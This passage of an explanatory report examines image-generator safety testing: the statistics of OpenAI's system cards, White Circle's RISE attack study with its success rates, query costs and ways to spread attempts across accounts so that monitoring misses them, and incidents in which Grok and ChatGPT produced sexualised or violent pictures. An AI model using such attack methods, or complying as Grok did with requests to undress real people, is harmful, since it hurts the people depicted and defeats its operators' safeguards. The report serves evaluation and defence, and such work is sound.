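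The share of Images 2.0 pictures that were unsafe and uncaught also changed between cards, from 0.9% in the model's own card to 1.64% in the 2.5 card. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but it may have revised the prompts, the grader or its interpretation of the policy. Headline figures from successive cards therefore can't establish a trend, and only models tested together can be compared.

### How small the differences are

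OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts behind each percentage in the 2.5 card, but possible counts can be worked out from the percentages. The results for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, with one unsafe picture from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0. Multiples of these numbers would also fit. The overall results are consistent with about 3,112 prompts, the same number as in the Images 2.0 test, and with 34, 44 and 51 unsafe pictures.

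On those counts, the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% for sexual content is a difference of three pictures. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If the models were equally good, each such prompt would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The clearest result possible with four failures and one is that three prompts defeated only Images 2.0 and none defeated only Sunburst. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so

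p = 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25

which is far above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance.

None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown reached that limit, overall or for any subject. A rate of zero can be just as uncertain. Both 2.5 versions scored 0.00% on extremism, but the percentages for that subject fit a set of only 39 prompts, and zero failures in 39 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

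Both 2.5 versions drew safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 and had significantly fewer prompts blocked. This suggests that the generator, or the checks and instructions that guide it, improved more clearly than the overall protection did.

The overall counts also suggest that a working prompt often does not carry over between versions. The difference between Images 2.0's 51 failures and Sunburst's 34 was not statistically significant, but it would have been if mostly the same prompts had defeated both. At most about nine of Sunburst's failures can have come from prompts that also defeated Images 2.0. If the reconstructed counts are right, most of the prompts that worked on one version therefore failed on the other. Some of that turnover is chance, since a prompt that failed once might still work on a second attempt.

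### What a fixed test can't measure

The share of blocked prompts isn't the share of unsafe pictures that the filters caught, because some blocked prompts might have produced safe pictures. Suppose that all of the 21.9% of prompts blocked with Sunburst would otherwise have produced unsafe pictures. The safeguards would then have caught

21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09) ≈ 95%

of the unsafe pictures. If only a quarter of the blocked prompts would have produced unsafe pictures, the share caught would be 83%. The number of unsafe pictures shown is the same in both cases. The Images 2.0 card avoided this uncertainty by generating the pictures first and then testing the filters on them.

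Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card reports over-refusal, which the GPT-4o results show can be a large cost.

The automated grader can also be wrong. For Images 2.0, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements on each picture, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones, such as failing to recognise a particular politician. A violating picture that the grader misses counts as safe, and because the safe group is so large, even a small error rate matters. If 1% of the Sunburst pictures graded safe were actually violations, the true rate of unsafe pictures shown would be 1.86% instead of 1.09%.

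OpenAI's test uses a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the filters stop an attacker who rewords a prompt after a refusal. OpenAI's service blocked all of Choi and colleagues' direct requests for political images, and a fixed test made up of those requests would have given it a perfect score. Most of the indirect versions they selected got through. OpenAI's test prompts are harder than plain requests, but the company chose them before the test, so the results apply only to that set.

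OpenAI can still use a fixed test to detect a new version that is much worse than the last and to see which subjects need attention. In the Images 2.5 test, the category that combines violent and nonviolent wrongdoing had the highest failure rate for both versions, reaching 3.27% for Flare.

### Developer interfaces and other companies

ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) reports that Images 2.6 launched in ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer interface at the same time. The safeguards may differ between the two. OpenAI's GPT-4o card describes refusals by the chat model as the first line of defence in both, but the developer interface also lets customers choose a less restrictive moderation level. The 2.5 card limits its findings to the configurations tested and doesn't name a moderation level, so its rates may not apply to customers who choose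 the less restrictive one.

Developers may also get more detailed feedback. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide to DALL·E 3 on the Azure cloud service, explains that a blocked request returns the violation's category and severity. The severity could guide an attacker's search in the same way as Google's confidence scores.

Google Cloud and Black Forest Labs publish filter settings and error codes for developers, but a customer can't learn from them how often a determined user gets a prohibited picture. It is unclear whether those two companies, xAI or Midjourney publish failure rates comparable to OpenAI's.

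Outside tests can't simply fill the gap. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, on a public set of prompts called T2ISafety. In its tests, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Google's 52% shouldn't be compared with the 98.9% of Sunburst's prompts that ended without an unsafe picture, because the prompts, the judges and the definitions of a violation all differed.

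## 2026: what remains when success is checked by people

OpenAI and most researchers who attack image generators use a program to judge whether a picture is a violation, and an inaccurate program can make a useless attack look successful. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at White Circle, an AI security company, compared several of these programs with human labels and then re-tested earlier attacks under a stricter standard. Most of the earlier attacks achieved little or nothing on current commercial systems. White Circle's own attack, also called RISE, succeeded, but its search took thousands of queries.

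### The human labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues had members of their own team sort about 1,300 pictures, from several generators and kinds of harm, into three groups: no violation or a weak one, borderline, and explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes. Most of the nudity pictures got independent labels from three or four people. The labelers had almost no instructions and no examples, so the labels reflect their ordinary judgement more than any company's detailed policy.

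The study measures how well the labellers agreed with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of paired labels that agree, and C the share that would agree by chance. If labellers agreed 75% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, κ would be 0.5. The measured κ for nudity was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. For violence, self-injury, suicide and hate on DALL·E 3, it was between 0.24 and 0.38, with hate the lowest. People disagreed fairly often even about nudity, the clearest subject.

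Kharlapenko and colleagues designed the attack and also decided which pictures counted as successes. They don't report whether the labellers knew which attack had produced each picture. Because agreement was only moderate, a slight bias in doubtful cases could change the results. Outside labellers would have been a useful check.

### What the automated judges missed

The study reports two rates because a judge can wrongly flag pictures or miss violations. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that people also labelled as violations. Recall is the share of human-labelled violations that the judge flagged. For nudity on DALL·E 3, the team labelled 189 pictures and found 53 explicit violations. The counts below are approximate, reconstructed from the published rates.

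| Judge | Pictures flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, a nudity detector | 6 | 4 | 67% | 8% |
| InternVL2, a vision-language model | 120 | 42 | 35% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the study's criteria | 55 | 37 | 67% | 70% |

NudeNet missed 49 of the 53 violations. InternVL2 found most of them but also flagged about 78 other pictures, some of which people may have considered borderline. A researcher would therefore underestimate a real attack with NudeNet, and could report success with InternVL2 for an attack that mostly produced acceptable pictures.

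Kharlapenko and colleagues summarise NudeNet's recall on well-defended systems as 4–8%, but their detailed results vary more. Recall was 5% on Google's Nano Banana 2, 8% on DALL·E 3, 12% on Nano Banana Pro and 24% on GPT-Image-2, the developer version of OpenAI's Images 2.0. It was 55% on Leonardo.ai, a generator with much weaker barriers. Recall is probably lower on the well-defended systems because their output filters have already removed the pictures a conventional detector would recognise. The remaining pictures are mainly ones that such detectors miss, so a judge that works like the filter will miss them too.

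To calibrate a better judge, the team wrote success criteria for each kind of harm and gave them to Gemini, which scores each picture from 0 to 1. They revised the criteria in pilot runs whenever Gemini gave harmless pictures high scores. The criteria were final before the main comparisons, apart from minor adjustments for some generators. On 582 labelled pictures with sexual content, raising the score threshold for success from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 70% to 95% but cut recall from 84% to 39%. They chose 0.7 and had people confirm the nudity results. They deliberately included extra pictures with high Gemini scores in the main nudity sample, so it probably contains too few of the violations that Gemini missed, and Gemini's true recall may be lower.

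Six other vision-language models agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of the 582 pictures, so the results are less likely to depend on some peculiarity of Gemini. GPT-4.1 could not serve as a judge because it refused to score 242 of the pictures.

A bad judge does more damage when an attack is trained on its scores, because the attack gets better at raising those scores instead of producing violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained three earlier attacks with the kind of judge each had originally used, then scored the same output with Gemini. They ran RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 and the other two on an open-weight generator. They reimplemented FGPI because no usable code was available.

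| Attack | Success according to its own judge | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | 73.3% of prompts | 6.7% of prompts |
| RPG-RT | 52% of prompts (17 of 33) | 0.3% of pictures (3 of 990) |

The fall in the last row looks larger than it is because the denominators differ. Three pictures could have come from three different prompts, so up to 9% of RPG-RT's prompts may have succeeded, which is still far below 52%.

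All three attacks succeeded more often when the team retrained them with Gemini as the judge. The success rate rose from 0% to 13.0% of pictures for curiosity-driven red-teaming and from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI, but only from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT on DALL·E 3. RPG-RT's few successes also depended on starting prompts that people had written, and it had none when the team substituted simpler ones.

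### Earlier attacks on DALL·E 3

The team also ran SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, three attacks that rewrite prompts. They first reproduced each attack on an older open-weight generator to check that their version worked.

| Attack | Originally reported, open-weight generator | Repeated, open-weight generator | DALL·E 3, checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% |
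| MACPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The repeats came so close to the original results that faulty copies probably don't explain the zeros. The SneakyPrompt test used the official code and a collection of about 200 prompts. If all of them went to DALL·E 3, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. For PGJ and MACPrompt, the team had to use a different language model because the original ones now refuse the task.

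Prompts that other researchers had published did little better. The team sent DALL·E 3 two sets of 1,024 prompts from an attack called DREAM, and Gemini classified 0.8% as successes. None worked on GPT-Image-2.

These results contrast with the human-judged test by Lyu and colleagues, in which Ring-A-Bell succeeded on DALL·E 3 for 27.0% of nudity prompts and PLA for 45.1%. White Circle re-tested neither attack, so its zeros don't refute those figures. Automated judging can't explain the higher figures, because people judged those images. Lyu and colleagues' six judges may have accepted milder pictures as violations, and they had four pictures per prompt to choose from. OpenAI may also have changed its filters between the two tests. Human judgments are weak evidence unless the study also reports the standard the judges applied.

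### The effect of a stricter threshold

Tightening an existing filter can stop an attack that was trained to beat it. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran FLUX.2-klein, an open-weight generator, behind OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores content for sexual material, and blocked anything that scored above a threshold. They trained FGPI and curiosity-driven red-teaming with Gemini's verdicts at a permissive threshold of 0.85, then lowered the threshold for finished pictures to 0.05 and changed nothing else.

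| Attack | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of pictures, judged by Gemini rather than by people. Each FGPI test used 75 prompts, with five rewrites of each. If that produced 375 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

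Training at the strict threshold of 0.05 failed because the attacks had almost no successful examples to learn from. While collecting examples for FGPI, the team got 51 prohibited pictures from 1,444 queries (one in 28) at a threshold of 0.85, but only 3 from 1,550 (about one in 517) at 0.05. A strict filter can therefore make an attack harder to train as well as block prohibited pictures.

RISE overcame this shortage. Averaged over three separate runs, 4.75% of its prompts succeeded at the strict threshold, again according to Gemini. Because each prompt had three chances, as few as 1.6% of the pictures could have succeeded, but the rate is clearly above zero.

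The study does not report how many legitimate requests the strict threshold would block. With a limit of 0.05, the system would reject a picture that the moderation tool scored at only 0.06, and pictures with such low scores might include swimwear, medical illustrations or classical sculpture.

### What RISE achieved

RISE is a black-box attack that searches automatically for general approaches instead of refining individual prompts. A publicly available language model with its refusals removed proposes approaches and writes prompts, and Gemini scores the resulting pictures. In the discovery stage, RISE uses 2,500 queries to find and revise approaches. It then keeps the best five unchanged and uses up to 1,500 queries on new prompts.

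Each prompt is run three times and counts as a success if at least one of the three pictures is a violation. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded for nudity.

| Generator | Discovery stage, confirmed by people | Reuse stage, according to Gemini | Reuse stage, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |

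Human reviewers rejected between 35% and 45% of the successes that Gemini had counted in the reuse stage. Without their check, the study would have overstated its attack's success, though by much less than the older judges overstated that of some earlier attacks. The confirmed rates may be slightly low, because people checked only the candidates Gemini selected, so any violations it missed went uncounted.

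These percentages also come from fairly small counts. A full 1,500 queries would make 500 prompts, and 3.27% of those is about 16. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 5%, and the actual range is wider because the prompts share only five approaches and so are not independent.

GPT-Image-2 was the hardest of the three to attack. Leonardo.ai offered far less resistance, with 40.1% of prompts succeeding in the discovery stage alone.

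### Higher but less certain rates for other harms

For other subjects, Gemini flagged so many pictures that the team didn't check them all. Instead they labelled a sample for each combination of subject and generator, measured Gemini's precision on it, and multiplied:

adjusted rate = Gemini's success rate × precision

For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, Gemini counted 54.9% of prompts as successes with a precision of 0.38, which gives 20.9%.

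| Subject | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

DALL·E 3 had the highest confirmed attack success rate for nudity but by far the lowest for self-injury. That self-injury rate is the only figure in this table that people checked in full. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity, but nearly a third of the hate prompts succeeded against it. A ranking of generators by overall safety would hide these differences. The attacks also differed between generators. For DALL·E 3, the team used another language model to write the self-injury and violence prompts after the usual model's prompts produced too few violations.

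The adjustment is rough. For hate and suicide on the two newer generators, one person labelled 30 high-scoring pictures for each pairing of category and generator. A measured precision of 0.60 from 30 pictures could reflect a true value between about 0.42 and 0.75, so the adjusted rate for suicide on GPT-Image-2 could be between roughly 5% and 9%. The calculation also applies the precision measured on single pictures to whole prompts, each of which produced three pictures. A prompt with several flagged pictures is more likely to include at least one real violation, so the adjusted rate may be too low.

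### Discovery cost and reuse cost

The reuse-stage rates give the reuse cost. Every prompt uses three queries, so

reuse cost = 3 / success rate per prompt

For DALL·E 3 this is 3 / 0.1333, or about 23 queries. The table adds the 2,500 queries used for discovery, divided among different numbers of successes.

| Generator | Reuse cost | Average with discovery, 10 successes | 100 successes | 1,000 successes |
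|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 23 | 273 | 48 | 25 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 32 | 282 | 57 | 34 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92 | 342 | 117 | 94 |

Discovery accounts for most of the cost of making ten pictures on all three generators, but very little of the cost of making a thousand.

The table leaves out successes from the discovery stage. At the confirmed rates, 2,500 queries would have yielded about 43 successful prompts on DALL·E 3, 48 on Nano Banana 2 and 13 on GPT-Image-2. A person who wanted a single picture could stop at the first success, probably long before the full 2,500 queries. On GPT-Image-2, the discovery stage averaged 197 queries per success.

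The query count for reuse applies to new prompts written with a known approach. Someone given a finished prompt that has already worked might need far fewer queries, but the study doesn't measure how often successful prompts work again.

### What an operator watching accounts could detect

If an operator's monitoring gave each attack query an independent 1% chance of getting the account closed, the discovery stage would use up about 25 accounts. An attacker with only one account would have almost no chance of completing that stage. With reuse, the same attacker would have about an 82% chance of at least one success on DALL·E 3, and 52% on GPT-Image-2, by the time the account was closed.

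Monitoring therefore works best against the person who searches, if the search is recognisable. A detector that looks for near-copies would have less to match with RISE than with some older attacks. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, RISE's prompts had an average similarity of between 0.54 and 0.64 to the prompts they started from, compared with 0.81 for RPG-RT. A detector that counts blocked requests would not depend on this similarity, but Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't test any account monitoring or report whether a provider suspended them.

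The study also found that approaches discovered on one generator could serve as a starting point for a search on another, so an attacker might do part of the searching on a private system or on one run by a less watchful company.

If one person completes the search and shares the approaches, others can skip the search and reuse them. Suppose a thousand people each try ten prompts, at three queries per prompt. If every prompt has an independent chance of success at the confirmed rate, about 760 people would get at least one prohibited picture from DALL·E 3, and about 280 would from GPT-Image-2. No account would send more than thirty queries, and Chen and colleagues' classifier detector needs fifty before it can make a comparison. The operator would have to recognise the approach across many users who each send different prompts.

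White Circle is withholding the approaches, the successful prompts and the pictures. It plans to publish the search program, the local test system and some of the judging criteria, so others would still have to run the search themselves to find prompts that work. In Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), the company says its tools are public and do not depend on cutting-edge infrastructure. The study ran its language model on four H200 graphics processors, which are expensive data-centre hardware, but smaller equipment can run a model of that size.

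### The October follow-up

Both companies released newer image models after the original tests, and White Circle attacked those too. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which relays a report by Startup Fortune, RISE succeeded on 20.7% of its attempts against Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% against GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. An attempt again counted as a success if at least one of three pictures was a violation. At those rates, reuse would take about 14 queries instead of 32 on Google's generator, and about 38 instead of 92 on OpenAI's.

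The increase may be smaller than it looks. EURweb compares the new figures with 9.5% and 3.3%, the rates that people confirmed in the original study. It describes the new judging criteria as calibrated against human reviewers but doesn't state that people confirmed the new pictures. If 20.7% and 7.8% are Gemini's counts, they should be compared with 15.8% and 5.1%, the original counts before people checked them. If people rejected the same share as before, the confirmed rates would be about 12.4% and 5.0%.

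Chance could also play a part, because each search may find better or worse approaches. On the local test system, individual runs with the same language model scored between 3.67% and 5.57%, although some had more queries than others. The reported increases that more than double the rate are larger than this variation, but the smaller, adjusted increases are not.

The press accounts also don't make clear whether RISE started from scratch on the newer models. If it began with approaches that had worked on the older ones, the newer models faced a stronger attack, and the comparison partly measures the improvement in the attack.

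### A fixed test and an adaptive one

In OpenAI's own test, the share of sexual prompts that ended in an unsafe picture fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare. But White Circle's rate for the corresponding models rose from 3.3% to 7.8%.

The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, partly because White Circle gave each prompt three chances to produce a violating picture. Its rate per picture is between a third of its rate per prompt, if every successful prompt produced one violating picture, and the full rate, if every one produced three. That range is 1.1% to 3.3% of pictures for GPT-Image-2 and 2.6% to 7.8% for Flare. OpenAI's figure for GPT-Image-2 is within the first range. Its figure for Flare is below the second, but it probably rests on two failures in 193 prompts. A test that small could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate, and two failures would be compatible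 with a true rate of up to about 3.7%.

The tests also differ in method. OpenAI gave both versions the same prompts, while RISE adapts to each generator. RISE can therefore find weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts would miss, but a higher rate may reflect either weaker safeguards or luck in the search.

Different judges and definitions could raise or lower the figures. A fixed test can even produce the higher failure rate, as the one in *A Safety Report* did for Nano Banana Pro.

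The interface may also affect the results. White Circle used the developer interface and, in its main GPT-Image-2 tests, the stricter of OpenAI's two moderation settings. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 does not specify a moderation setting.

A real regression remains possible. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two explanations from White Circle, which has proved neither. More capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or the companies may have put capability ahead of protection. OpenAI says the safeguards for Images 2.5 build on the same foundations as those for 2.0, with additions for new risks. That fits the first explanation somewhat better, since a generator that understands indirect requests better can produce more violations with similar filters. But it doesn't establish that the filters performed equally well.

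White Circle has a commercial interest in the result, since evidence that companies' safeguards fail can help sell outside security testing. Its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent evaluations because AI laboratories now test their own systems and set their own standards. The same criticism applies in part to White Circle, which designed the attack, labelled the pictures and publicised the findings. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the original study, and Watson reports that neither OpenAI nor Google initially responded about the newer models.

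Some coverage made the findings sound worse for current products than they were. The 13% rate was for DALL·E 3 through the developer interface, but Infobae's headline attributed it to ChatGPT, and Diario Popular's *investigadores lograron que el generador de imágen de OpenAI creara desnudos* attributed it to OpenAI's generators in general. Takoe Kino's *GPT Image 2 от OpenAI против Nano Banana 2 от Google* (2026) reported that OpenAI would switch DALL·E 3 off on 12 May 2026. If so, the most widely quoted rate was for a model that had already been withdrawn when the newspapers printed it, and the study's 3.27% rate for GPT-Image-2 was a better guide to what OpenAI was then offering.

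## 2024–2026: repairs after exposure, account enforcement, law and unfiltered models

When a filter fails in public, the company has to repair it while people are still exploiting the failure. It may block a particular prompt and perhaps close copies of it, or correct the underlying weakness so that no wording produces the prohibited picture. The only way to tell which repair was made is to test new wordings, as journalists or outside researchers did in several well-known cases.

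### Microsoft Designer, January to March 2024

On 24 January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift were spreading on the social network X. They were viewed more than 45 million times before they were removed, according to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members were using Microsoft's free tool Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities. Microsoft could not confirm that the Swift pictures came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

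SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Microsoft had strengthened Designer's prompt filter by 29 January, at most five days after the first wide exposure, though the channel may have been using Designer for much longer. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user's complaint that requests for several celebrities now returned generic women. This seems to go beyond blocking prompts, because the tool had stopped drawing these people at all. Customers could no longer make harmless pictures of them either, although OpenAI had never meant DALL·E 3, the generator behind Designer, to draw public figures.

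Copilot Designer, a second Microsoft product built on DALL·E 3, was in the news six weeks later. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had begun testing it in November 2023 and had reported his findings internally. The pictures it generated included violence and drug use, and SiliconANGLE reported that CNBC had successfully repeated his tests. Fortune (2024) reported that Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to American regulators on 6 March 2024. Five days later, Stuff (2024) tried some of the prompts from the news coverage and found that Copilot Designer now refused them.

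Those refusals show that Microsoft blocked particular prompts, but not whether other wordings still produced the same pictures. Some of the blocked phrases were also common labels in political debate, so the repair must have stopped harmless requests too. Jones's complaint concerned different subjects from the Swift pictures, so it isn't evidence that the January repair failed.

### Grok, December 2025 to February 2026

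Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, where users can publicly address it and it replies publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok carried out plain requests, so users hardly needed an attack.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many sexualized images Grok had made. The Times reviewed nine days of posts for *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The Center used AI-assisted analysis on a sample of 20,000 pictures, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its estimate covered 11 days, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

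| Estimate | Period | Pictures posted | Sexualised pictures | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 9 days | over 4.4 million | at least 1.8 million (41%) | women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | about 4.6 million | about 3.0 million (65%) | everyone |

With a sample of 20,000 pictures, the second estimate has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way, so the gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from who is counted and what counts as sexualised. The group's figure for women was almost two million, close to the newspaper's. Both totals include bikini pictures, many of which are legal. Even the lower estimate is about 200,000 sexualised pictures a day, or more than two a second.

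The repairs came in steps:

- **5 January 2026.** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users.
- **9 January.** Grok's account on X began requiring a paid subscription to make or edit pictures. The separate Grok app remained open to people who didn't pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
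- **14 January.** X announced restrictions meant to stop Grok from undressing real people, as reported by Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Some of them applied only in places where such pictures are illegal, including the UK.
- **Within days.** The Verge found that people in the UK could still make such edits with free accounts, according to TechSpot (2026).
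- **By early February.** Nine Reuters reporters tried dozens of prompts and still obtained sexualised pictures, as Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) summarises.

The first restriction came about two weeks after the flood began, and the second about three weeks after. The Reuters report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, found that Grok's public account was no longer producing pictures on the same scale, but that the chatbot still complied in private, even when the reporters told it that the person in the photograph would be humiliated. X had left much of the weakness in place, but closing the most visible outlet still mattered, because a picture posted in public reply to a woman's own photograph reaches her and her followers immediately.

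### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok, January to July 2026

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported two separate problems to OpenAI in 2026. The first was a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures, including pictures of real people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company discovered the problem on 1 January, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. OpenAI later said it had fixed the problem. In June Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made by a different method.

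The second problem was a prompt that led ChatGPT to draw gory and sexualised scenes with invented adults. The BBC reported it on 18 June without publishing the prompt, and Capital FM carried the report as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. Mindgard believes that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the block was easy to evade. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company added safeguards against "this type of prompt", but slightly altered versions still got through.

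In *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, Mindgard inferred that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency. An outsider can't confirm this, because a broad repair with a few gaps would produce the same result in a short test, and Mindgard, which sells such tests, doesn't report what share of its variations succeeded. The follow-up does establish that the weakness had outlasted two attempts at repair.

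The same prompt also worked on Grok. Mindgard found this on 11 June, reported it the next day and again received an automated reply. About a month later the prompt still worked for Mindgard, but Grok repeatedly refused it when journalists tried, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which is compatible with both results. If one attempt in ten worked, for example, five attempts in a row would all fail 59% of the time. A handful of attempts is therefore poor evidence of either a repair or a high success rate.

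### How long the repairs took

| Case | Exposure or report | First known repair | Time | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, celebrities | 24 January 2024 | by 29 January | at most 5 days | a user complained that celebrities no longer appeared |
| Copilot Designer, violence and other subjects | 6 March 2024 (letters) | by 11 March | at most 5 days | particular prompts blocked |
| Grok, edits of real people | late December 2025 | 9 January 2026 | about 2 weeks | still possible in early February |
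| ChatGPT, real people | 28 January 2026 | date missing | missing | another approach worked in June |
| ChatGPT, gore and nudity | May 2026 | by 18 June | under 7 weeks | variations still worked |
| Grok, gore and nudity | 12 June 2026 | none known by 14 July | over a month | still worked for Mindgard in July |

Publicity seems to have hastened several of these repairs. Jones had been testing for about four months before he wrote to the regulators, and some of the prompts were blocked within five days of his letters. OpenAI sent an automated reply to Mindgard's report and did more after the BBC called. These cases reached the press, though, often because a private report had achieved little. Companies may promptly repair many other weaknesses without outsiders noticing, so the table doesn't show a typical repair time.

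A quick repair limits how many people can use a known approach, but it can't remove pictures already made. In the Swift case, the pictures had 45 million views before X removed them. Even five days is enough time for someone who needs only a few requests.

### Identity, payment and rate limits

Some defences target users instead of individual requests. On 9 January 2026, X put Grok's image tools behind a subscription. Fortune (2026) noted that customers with a payment card on file would in theory be easier to identify if they misused the tools, but experts, regulators and victims told the magazine that the restriction was no solution.

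An identity check makes people fear the consequences of misuse and makes it harder to open a second account after a suspension, but it doesn't make the filter harder to bypass. Fear of the consequences can deter even an attacker whose first request would succeed, because the operator may later identify the picture and its maker. The difficulty of opening another account wouldn't stop him, since he would already have the picture he wanted.

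Grok's restriction also shut out most honest users, because they had no subscription. It may well have reduced abuse mainly by reducing all use. More generally, an identity check requires all users to give the company personal details that a data breach or a government demand could expose. This is a serious risk for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident drawing political cartoons.

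Rate limits intrude less on privacy but are less effective against these attackers. X originally offered Grok's free image tools with daily limits. Such a limit restricts one person who sends thousands of requests, but the large volume of requests to Grok could come from many people who each sent a few.

### Later review and suspension

An operator can also check pictures after delivering them. This check can be slower and more thorough because the customer is not waiting for it, and the operator can repeat it when somebody reports a new attack. OpenAI told the BBC that it combines automated systems with human review.

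Later review of prohibited pictures that got past the filters is useful against people who reuse a working approach, even when each success takes few requests. If review detects 30% of these pictures, independently for each one, someone who makes one picture has a 70% chance of never being noticed, while someone who makes ten has only about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰). But review comes too late to stop the first picture, which its maker may already have saved or posted.

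The volume of pictures limits how much people can review. If an automated check wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 4 billion pictures that OpenAI's services produce each week, reviewers would receive 4 million harmless pictures a week. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 830 people working full time. The reviewers would also see customers' private pictures, including family photographs uploaded for editing. Keeping pictures for later review reduces customers' privacy even if no person ever opens them.

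A company that suspends accounts needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. After the Swift pictures, Microsoft warned that users who repeatedly tried to break its policies might lose access. X has said it suspends offending accounts, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*.

If a single flag triggers suspension, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, has a 63% chance of losing the account within a year. If the operator waits for three flags, the chance falls to 8%. The three-flag rule would catch many attackers who need dozens of requests, but it can't stop one who succeeds by the third request in time, because he has failed at most twice. A stricter rule would suspend more honest customers, and for a business built on the service, a wrongful suspension is far worse than a refused picture.

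A stateful detector could supply some of the flags by linking failed requests. Human review before a suspension and a working appeals process would reduce the harm from mistakes, but both take time, and a real attacker keeps the account in the meantime.

### Taking the suppliers to court

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. According to the company, the group used stolen customer credentials to access Microsoft's hosted AI services, built tools to evade the safeguards, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited pictures. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

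The case exposes a weakness in identity checks. If an attacker uses a stolen credential, the account's records identify the customer it was stolen from, and an automatic suspension would punish that customer. The operator has to notice that someone else is using the account, perhaps because its requests suddenly come from new places or concern new subjects.

Legal action is much too slow to stop an attack that takes only a few requests. It is probably more useful for stopping people who find ways around the filters and supply them to others. A court order against one supplier may cut off many customers who lacked the resources to find a method themselves. Legal action is a weaker deterrent to people who publish a method anonymously and for free, or who live where a court's judgment is hard to enforce.

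### The EU ban: safeguards, not perfect prevention

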